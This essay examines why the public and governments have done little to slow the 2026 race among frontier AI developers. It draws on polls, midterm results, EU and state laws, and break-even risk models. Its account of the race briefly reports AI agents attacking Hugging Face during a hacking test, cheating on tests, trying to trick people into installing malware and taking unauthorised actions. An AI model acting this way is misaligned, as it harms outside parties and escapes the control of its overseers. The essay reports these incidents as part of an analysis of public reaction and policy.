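# Why the public has not reacted more strongly to the race between frontier AI developers: the competing explanations

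## The puzzle and how it has been stated

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as competent as people in every kind of thinking that matters, and then superintelligence, which would outdo people. Some of their leaders have said publicly for more than a decade that such systems might destroy humanity. By December 2026 the United States, home to most of these companies, still had no federal law halting or slowing this work, and no mass movement had formed to demand one.

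Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* collects many blunt warnings about the technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, himself a pessimist, said in July 2026 that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90% (quoted in the newsletter writer thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). If destroying civilisation meant killing the roughly eight billion people now alive, even a 2% chance would amount to 160 million expected deaths.

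### The race in 2026

A company races when rivals lead it to develop AI faster than it otherwise would, with some loss of safety. The public saw what that loss might look like in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called such behaviour a "warning shot" and added that agents had schemed to cheat on tests and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, though Fortune (2026) reported that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

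On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone together. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed, and the most senior people signed at a higher rate than the rest.

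Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the companies must slow the improvement of their models. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). This process, known as recursive self-improvement, might raise the risk of people losing control, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and Altman and Elon Musk both backed him (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Within two days, President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He blamed the calls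 on "very negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen" (quoted in full in Hopkins, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traces the refusal to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive.

The autumn followed the same pattern. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee that is to meet by the end of January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules and said that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this delay very substantial in a race where the American companies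 are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The pause was only partial, because smaller-scale research continued (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). A few weeks earlier, an outside group had concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's appeals (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)). Eleven weeks after the first essay, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

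### Two ways of putting the puzzle

The question predates ChatGPT. Gooen (2021) raised it in December 2021 in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion board for people who want to do the most good with limited means. Several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and Gooen wrote that a company that succeeded might be able to talk some people into almost anything, hack into government weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy and sabotage its competitors' efforts. He would have expected governments to notice if a company had announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, but he described the response to AGI as "crickets."

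He considered three answers that people had already given him. The companies might be absurdly overconfident, and he granted that most of the world thought so. Governments might be incompetent. He partly agreed, and added that governments can start paying attention quickly, especially in the United States. Or AGI might arrive so gradually that no company gains a decisive lead. He was unsure about this, but found it hard to see how anyone could build such a general technology without creating some kind of international security problem.

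The comparison with a nuclear arsenal rests on a few assumptions. Gooen was thinking mainly of a company seizing power, and only secondarily of a system escaping control, so he expected the state to object because its own position was under threat. He also assumed that the two announcements deserve similar belief, which they did not get in 2021, because everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked and nobody had seen an AGI. AGI also comes with a promise of cures and wealth, while a private arsenal would offer the neighbours nothing. One commenter, Jackson Wagner, questioned whether the silence was unusual. He argued that governments had been almost as silent about plans to settle Mars, replace national currencies and make fusion power cheap, so silence might be the normal response to any grand corporate plan. Another commenter replied that governments do attend to the parts of those ventures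 that look real, such as rocket launches and tax evasion through cryptocurrency. If that is right, governments were silent about AGI in 2021 mostly because it did not look real to them.

When asked what "minding" would look like, Gooen listed politicians discussing AGI in public, security officials talking to the companies, early legislation, and government reports on possible scenarios. Several of these signs have since appeared. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and in October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a federal "super intelligence" unit, though iDNES.cz describes the unit's task as keeping America in the lead. The puzzle has therefore changed since Gooen wrote in 2021, from why nobody in power was paying attention to why so much attention has produced so little restraint.

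The Truthdig essay imagines a neighbour, Tom, an amateur chemist who mentions that his latest experiment might help to cure cancer, or might set off an explosion that levels the apartment complex. The narrator calls the emergency number, and the police take Tom's equipment away. The essay argues that the heads of the AI companies have told everyone on Earth much the same thing, and almost nobody has raised the alarm. The essayist does not think AGI is likely to kill everyone, but he argues that alarm is justified anyway, because a driver who says there may be a bomb under the car has given his passengers reason enough to demand that he stop, whether or not they believe him.

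This claim is stronger than Gooen's because it is meant to hold even for people who doubt the danger, but it does so only in part. The passenger should shout because stopping a car takes a minute and settles whether the danger is real. Stopping AI development would mean giving up a great deal, if the companies are right about the benefits, and no police search could show that the danger was imaginary. When a precaution requires a large sacrifice, the probability of the danger matters again. The essayist calls it irrelevant that scientists have several times announced a world-destroying technology and nothing came of it, but this is some evidence for anyone deciding how much to give up. AI companies, unlike Tom, might also have a motive to exaggerate. Gooen guessed that governments took talk of AGI for marketing, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council,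 called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but start-ups cannot (reported in Ya Libnan).

The story also assumes that the narrator can, without losing anything, make one call to an authority with the power and duty to act. Soares's version of the puzzle makes a similar assumption. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about it as experts disagree about AI. That is probably true, because inspectors have the legal power to close bridges and drivers can usually take another road. For frontier AI, in late 2026, the companies themselves are asking Congress to create such an inspector.

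Amodei (2026) objects instead to talk of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects this as fundamentally wrong because the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and how societies govern them. On that view, a sensible neighbour would ask Tom to work in a proper laboratory but let him carry on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei does more to assert than to argue that good practice can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic's strategy could not be justified without that claim.

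### What "no reaction" can mean

People who ask why nobody is reacting may mean any of four kinds of reaction. *Concern* is what people tell surveys they are worried about. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among those that decide how a person votes or where they put their effort. *Mobilisation* is political action that takes effort or money, whether protesting, donating, organising or voting on the issue. *Policy response* means laws, rules or agreements that bind or slow the developers.

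Public concern, voting priorities, protest and legislation do not always go together. A nurse in Ohio may tell a pollster that AI frightens her, yet vote on the price of health insurance, never attend a march, and live under a government that passes no law on AI. Disbelief in AGI could explain why someone is not worried, but not why she is worried and does not protest. A slow legislature could explain the lack of a law, but not the lack of protest. The distinction between concern and mobilisation matters most, because there are signs that the public is already concerned. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, blames campaigners for sounding the alarm before they had a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Policy may also change. According to The Business Times, growing public worry and the Democrats' victories in the November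 midterms have made safety legislation more likely.

People can also believe that AI is dangerous and still want the technology. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, is one example, and many members of the public may feel the same way.

### Terms the explanations rely on

The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to a person, each weighted by its probability. The forum post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives an example in which selfish and altruistic people would choose differently. Suppose that AGI today carries a 50% risk of extinction, that AGI in 70 years would carry 1%, and that a safe AGI would cure ageing. A selfish 55-year-old who waits can expect another 15 to 50 years of life. If she chooses AGI today, and a good outcome means 1,000 years of life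 (a conservative figure, since the post mentions millennia), she can expect 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 years. Someone who also values future generations would wait, because waiting raises the chance of a good future from 50% to 99%. The post is about how much risk people would tolerate, not why the public is quiet, but it combines self-interest, time horizon and altruism in a single choice.

A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a person reduces the value they place on future benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for about two fifths as much as the same benefit today. *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* distinguishes discounting based on values, which means caring less about people because they live later, from discounting because the distant effects of an action are harder to predict.

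The *person-affecting view* holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. *Longtermism*, by contrast, holds that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, should weigh heavily in present choices. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, argued that hardly anyone thinks this way, so people who warn about AI should talk about the near term.

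A *collective action problem* is a situation in which everyone would gain if all acted, but no one gains enough from acting alone. The companies describe their own position this way. The employees who signed the July letter accept that slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do best by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A citizen deciding whether to spend a Saturday at a protest faces a similar problem, but has far less influence over the outcome.

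Some writers explain the weak reaction by people's values: what they hope to gain from AI, how far ahead they look, and how much they will give up for others. Others point to disbelief, to the way fear and attention work, to the futility of acting alone, or to governments that move slowly even when voters are worried. Some deny the premise and say the public has already reacted a good deal.

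## How much reaction there has been: polls, elections and laws

Some people reject the premise that society has hardly reacted. In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued that events had already refuted a story that people worried about AI kept telling, in which a machine hacks a large computing cluster or does billions of dollars of damage and everyone forgets about it within days. Within a year, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, leading scientists had signed a statement that named extinction as a risk, and Congress had held hearings. AI was still nearly harmless at the time and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett reasoned that if chatbots could provoke that much activity, more dangerous systems would provoke much more.

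He expected this because people often think ahead and listen to experts, and because nobody needs special training to care about not being killed. He also expected AI to improve visibly over years rather than overnight, which would give everyone time to see and study its failures.

Barnett predicted that substantial regulation would come whether or not AI safety campaigners pushed for it, and that governments would adopt reasonable-looking rules against the most obvious dangers. He expected the rules to become stricter and broader as the systems improved, and the public to grow more afraid of losing control of them. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models, such as watching how a model behaves in a simulation or having a second model check its answers for lies. He worried more that governments would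 hastily pass bad rules than that they would do nothing.

### What the laws require

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document how the model works and summarise its training data. Makers of the largest models (generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations) must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies that sign the voluntary code accompanying the Act promise to assess several risks,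 including loss of control.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Each company decides how much risk to accept in its plan. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe.

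New York's RAISE Act requires similar plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

Barnett was right that governments would regulate AI. A company that sells a frontier model in both Europe and California now has legal duties it did not have when he wrote. He was also right that the public would not forget an AI that broke into someone else's computers. The attack on Hugging Face closely resembled the stories he had criticised, and in September it was still shaping the argument about a slowdown.

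His prediction of ever stricter rules has been less accurate at the federal level. The first piece of evidence he listed was Biden's order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The accord Trump signed with the companies twenty months later relies on promises, although the models had become far more capable by then. No federal law yet requires deception tests, though the prediction about them still has eight years to come true.

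Nobody can properly test the claim that regulation would have come without campaigners, because campaigners were active throughout. Barnett attributed the events of 2023 more to impressive new language models than to any special push. But one campaigning organisation, the Center for AI Safety, organised the statement on extinction, and another, the Future of Life Institute, published that year's open letter calling for a pause. Advocacy groups also sponsored California's SB 53. Better models probably made politicians willing to listen, but we don't know what they would have done without a draft bill from campaigners.

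Governments have acted on AI, but they have not slowed the race. All these measures leave companies free to improve their models as fast as they like. The European Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but its developer could go on training it in Texas.

### How worried people are

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack became news. In *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the AP reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About 8 in 10 of all respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under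 human control.

Some 39% of these people trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reported that 68% of adults surveyed earlier in the summer said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" can mean many things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the AP interviewed, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A pollster would count him as concerned, but couldn't tell from his answer which danger he would make sacrifices to avoid.

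People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report on supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, the voters he is least likely to ignore. Nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% preferred a pause.

Barnett expected fear to grow with the power of the systems, but it seems to have grown in a single jump. In Pew Research Center surveys that repeated the same question, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50% in 2025. The models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, but Americans as a whole did not become more worried. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar pattern in 2026. Between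 spring and early summer, the share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years stayed at about 39%, while opposition to a nearby data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI and other online services) rose by 12 points to 61%.

### Polls by campaigners, and questions about China

In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter rules, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the institute asked about international competition in 2024, three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a careful and controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

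The second question's wording favored the careful approach, so the result may overstate how many people reject the race with China. The question described that approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, but didn't mention that the fast approach might bring cures or new industries, or that China might get there first. Even someone who had never thought about the matter could tell which answer sounded responsible. A sponsor can also skew the findings, without the pollster cheating, by asking about catastrophes before asking about speed or by publishing only the results it likes.

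In another poll, from June 2026, registered voters had to choose between two views of new data centres, although they could easily believe both. 54% said that the centres were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said that they were important for national security and competing with China (reported in Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026)).

The AP and NORC avoided this problem by asking about each priority separately. About 8 in 10 adults said human control of AI was highly important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. If the second share was 45%, at least a quarter of adults (80 + 45 − 100 = 25%) held both views. Politicians can offer these people a voluntary accord and claim that it serves both priorities.

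The AI Policy Institute's polls are stronger evidence that Americans disliked haste than that they would accept falling behind China. Their broad finding of unease has held up, since AP and NORC, which were not campaigning for a slowdown, found much the same three years later.

The unease is weaker in parts of Asia. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians said they were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans did. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos recruits online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, the Chinese government probably faces less public pressure to slow down than the American government. That makes it harder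 to persuade worried Americans that both countries would stop together.

### What voters cared about in November 2026

After the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, pollsters published results on AI's influence that are hard to reconcile. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

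Both figures can be right, because the pollsters asked different kinds of question. Voters in NBC's poll rated each issue separately, so they could call several issues crucial. While 56% rated AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, 90% said the same of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave a high rating to nearly four of the five issues. Cygnal's figure comes from a ranking, in which the issues competed with one another. If every voter thought AI was the third most important issue, as many as 100% could rate it crucial or major, but nobody would choose it in a question that allowed only one answer.

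Other surveys from 2026 fit this explanation. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters in May to rate the importance of candidates' views on data centres, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October poll in which NBC made people choose a single issue. TrueDot.ai, whose survey OpenAI paid for, asked both kinds of question in the last week of the campaign.

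| What people had to do | Who asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | NBC exit poll, in Lundry | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Rate the importance of candidates' views on data centres | Napolitan News Service | 26% very, 45% somewhat |
| Say how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | TrueDot, in Lundry | 57% a lot or some |
| Say first whether those positions influenced their vote at all | TrueDot, in Lundry | 33% yes |
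| Choose the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot, in Lundry | 3% data centres |
| Choose the most important issue facing the country | NBC, October, in Reason | 3% AI data centres |
| Choose what drove their vote | Cygnal, in Mills | 1% AI |

The two middle results from TrueDot come from an experiment. The firm split its sample at random and asked the first half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It let the second half answer "not at all" before asking how much. The share reporting an influence was 57% in the first half and 33% in the second. Lundry explains that many people will give an issue some credit when asked how much it mattered, but many of them will say it did not matter if given that option. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split protects the comparison between the two halves, and NBC got the same 3%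 as TrueDot without OpenAI's funding.

The exit polls from NBC, CBS and the AP should probably count as one piece of evidence, because they may have surveyed the same voters. NBC and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, and the AP found about three quarters. In the 2025 elections, six news organisations, including these three, used a single survey by the research company SSRS (SSRS, 2025). CNN used SSRS again in 2026. The tables in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) draw on nearly 80,000 respondents, about the same number as the AP reports for its own poll.

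An issue can also rank low because of the options a poll offers. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* reports that the CNN Voter Poll asked people to choose the nation's top issue from the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration, so nobody could choose AI. The poll asked about AI data centres separately. Fewer than 3 in 10 Democratic voters called them crucial, although 65% thought that AI would mostly hurt society. More than half of the Democratic voters who expected harm therefore did not treat data centres, the closest thing to an AI issue in the poll, as crucial to their vote.

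Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used a finer method, in which people repeatedly choose the most important of a few issues until their choices produce a full ranking. In March 2026 AI came 30th out of 40 but was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. The firm did this work for a climate campaign, which has its own interest in talking about data centres. Reason similarly points out that the 3% in NBC's October poll is small, but that practically nobody would have given that answer in 2024.

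### Whether worry changed any votes

An issue can rank low and still decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about 223,000 votes out of 4.6 million. If 1% of voters, or 46,000 people, had switched to him because of AI, the margin would have moved by 92,000, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That is less than half of his winning margin. If 3% had switched, the margin would have moved by 276,000, and AI would have decided the race. But national polls don't show how many Ohioans switched, and many of the people who named AI as their top issue would have voted for Brown anyway.

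The evidence is mixed on whether data centres swayed the 2026 elections. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Reason argues that data centres mattered a great deal, but concedes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left less to distinguish the candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre nearby. These voters still voted mainly for Republicans, so party mattered more to them than data centres did.

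It is also unclear how much of this opposition is about AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harms from AI. When survey researchers asked people in August to explain their opposition in their own words, about 28% mentioned the environment and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it they could see and vote against. CBS News did find that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. But an exit poll question about data centres does not distinguish fear of superintelligence from worry about electricity bills. The 23% who called the issue crucial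 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share who voted mainly with the dangers of frontier AI in mind, and the true share is probably much closer to Cygnal's 1%.

Voters can treat AI as a low priority and still want the companies restrained. When Cygnal asked which industries the victorious Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. But a voter gives up nothing by saying so, and a politician who ignores the answer may lose very few votes.

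### Which kind of reaction is missing

Americans have organised against AI data centres planned near their homes. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, collected enough signatures to force a vote on land that their council had set aside for data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 local votes on data centres that Lundry followed that day. Petitioning takes up people's free time, so it counts as mobilisation. But blocking a data centre in one town need not slow the training of OpenAI's or Google's next model, because the company can build elsewhere. The closest equivalent aimed at the race itself was the July letter from employees of the AI companies, which most of their colleagues did not sign.

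Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they began to worry well before the events of 2026. Few treat it as a top issue, though its salience is rising from a very low level. There has been little mobilisation against the race between developers, though people have mobilised against data centres. Barnett was right to expect laws, and the European ones have real force, but no government has yet made a frontier developer slow down.

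## Utility: why a self-interested person might accept the risk

Perhaps people tolerate the race because they think the possible benefits justify the danger. In an online debate about AI regulation, one participant said that most people would accept that trade-off, including people who are neither narcissists nor psychopaths. The participant argued that even a low chance of living in something close to heaven outweighs a high chance of harm to oneself and others, perhaps by a factor of more than ten billion.

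If most people reasoned this way, that would explain their silence. They would have heard the warnings, believed them and decided to accept the risk.

Taken literally, the factor of ten billion means that a person should accept a gamble that succeeds only once in ten billion tries and otherwise kills her, which hardly anyone would do. But a much smaller prize is enough to justify an alarming risk.

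### The break-even risk

The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which a person is indifferent between taking the gamble and declining it. Suppose that a woman has 30 years left to live. If AI succeeds she will live for 1,000 years, and if it fails she will die at once. She counts every year equally. When the probability of catastrophe is p, the gamble gives her an average of (1 − p) × 1,000 years, so she gains from it if

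(1 − p) × 1,000 > 30, which means p < 1 − 30/1,000 = 97%.

She should accept a 90% chance of death, since a 10% chance of 1,000 years is worth 100 years to her. Even if AI only doubled her remaining years to 60, she would accept any risk below 50%.

The 55-year-old described earlier faces a more favourable gamble than this. She could have AGI today at a 50% risk of extinction or in 70 years at a 1% risk, but she would be 125 by then, so waiting means giving up AGI. A selfish person is in a hurry only when she might die before the safer version arrives. If the wait is only ten years and she has a 90% chance of reaching 65, she would choose to wait, because waiting gives her about 0.9 × 0.99 × 1,000 = 891 years, compared with 500 if she acts today.

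The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, but some people fear that a badly designed AI could keep them alive in misery. If one failure in ten led to enough suffering to cancel out the 1,000 good years, the break-even risk for the woman with 30 years left would fall from 97% to 88%. If she thought such suffering was more likely than that, she would refuse many more gambles.

### Surgery, and when to have it

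The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, because a healthy person can refuse to play. He prefers to compare humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without an operation, her small daily risk of death adds up. Surgery might kill her, but if it works she gains many years of better health. A world without superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

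His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without AI. If AI development succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, so people live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%. If AI adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33%, or 67% if life after AI is also twice as good.

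In this model, people can only get AI now or never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which is closer to what Amodei asked for in 2026. Waiting reduces the danger from AI, but some people die of other causes in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18%, which raises the chance of the prize by 2 percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and so of losing an 80% chance of the prize. That reduces her chance by 0.025 × 0.8, or 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so waiting is hardly worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50%, she gains 5 points from the first year's wait and loses only 1.25, so she should wait.

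The general rule has three ingredients. Call the yearly death rate without AI m₀ (1/40, or 0.025), the death rate after a success m₁ (1/1,400, or 0.0007), and the rate at which research reduces the danger r (about 0.105 for a fall of a tenth each year). People who count every year equally should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) = 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19%.

The best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary widely with the starting risk and the speed of safety research:

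| How much research cuts the risk each year | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| By 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| By 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting for safety research makes no sense if the research achieves nothing, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. Long waits make sense when the danger is large and falls slowly. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger belongs near the bottom of the table. If he is right, even a purely selfish person facing a 20% risk should want to slow down for more than a year.

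Age and health matter because they affect how much a person loses by waiting. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want AI sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Under his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left to live should wait only about 4 months and then accept a 48% risk. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. The formula understates how long young people should wait, because it spreads the chance of dying evenly over a person's life. A real 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade, so she loses almost nothing by waiting.

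Concern for relatives complicates the self-interested calculation. A grandmother might want AI delayed for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before releasing the system widely. Someone who accepted this would have little reason to oppose the race today, but should worry about whether the companies could stop later, because a developer only a few months ahead of its rivals cannot pause for long on its own. Bostrom doesn't draw a policy from his models, and he lists many ways a pause might backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects.

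A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that this analysis leaves out most of what ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand, but the analysis counts only healthy years. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethical view, not endorsing it as the whole. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but the calculation can explain the public's behaviour only if people care mostly about how long and how well they and others now alive will live.

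### Why more money justifies only so much risk

The calculations so far assume that a person's thousandth year is worth as much to her as her next one. Most people probably don't feel that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus for winning. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to the flip alone, so the bonus would persuade her to take it.

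*Diminishing returns* means that each extra unit of something good is worth less than the one before. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, but only about 14 times as valuable. This lowers the break-even risk in his simplest model from 97% to about 93%, which is still very high because the curve flattens slowly.

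Returns to income may diminish much faster. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied what this means for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is what a person consumes in a year, u(c) is the utility she gets from living that year, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times average annual consumption.

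How much risk a self-interested person should accept for a higher income depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as her income grows. With *logarithmic utility*, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her once her income has doubled, and each doubling adds the same amount of utility. With a *relative risk aversion* of 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and each doubling adds half as much utility as the last.

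Suppose that AI either kills her or multiplies her consumption by 100 without changing how long she lives. If we count her present consumption as 1 and set the utility of being dead at zero, the value of six gives these results:

If her utility is logarithmic, with u(c) = 6 + ln c, it is 6 today and 6 + ln 100 = 10.6 if AI succeeds. She breaks even when (1 − p) × 10.6 = 6, which is a risk p of about 43%.

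With a relative risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Her utility is 7 − 1 = 6 today and 7 − 0.01 = 6.99 if AI succeeds. She breaks even when (1 − p) × 6.99 = 6, so p is about 14%.

The second person's utility can never go above 7, however rich she becomes. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few doublings:

| AI multiplies her consumption by | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, risk aversion of 2 |
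|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14.2% |
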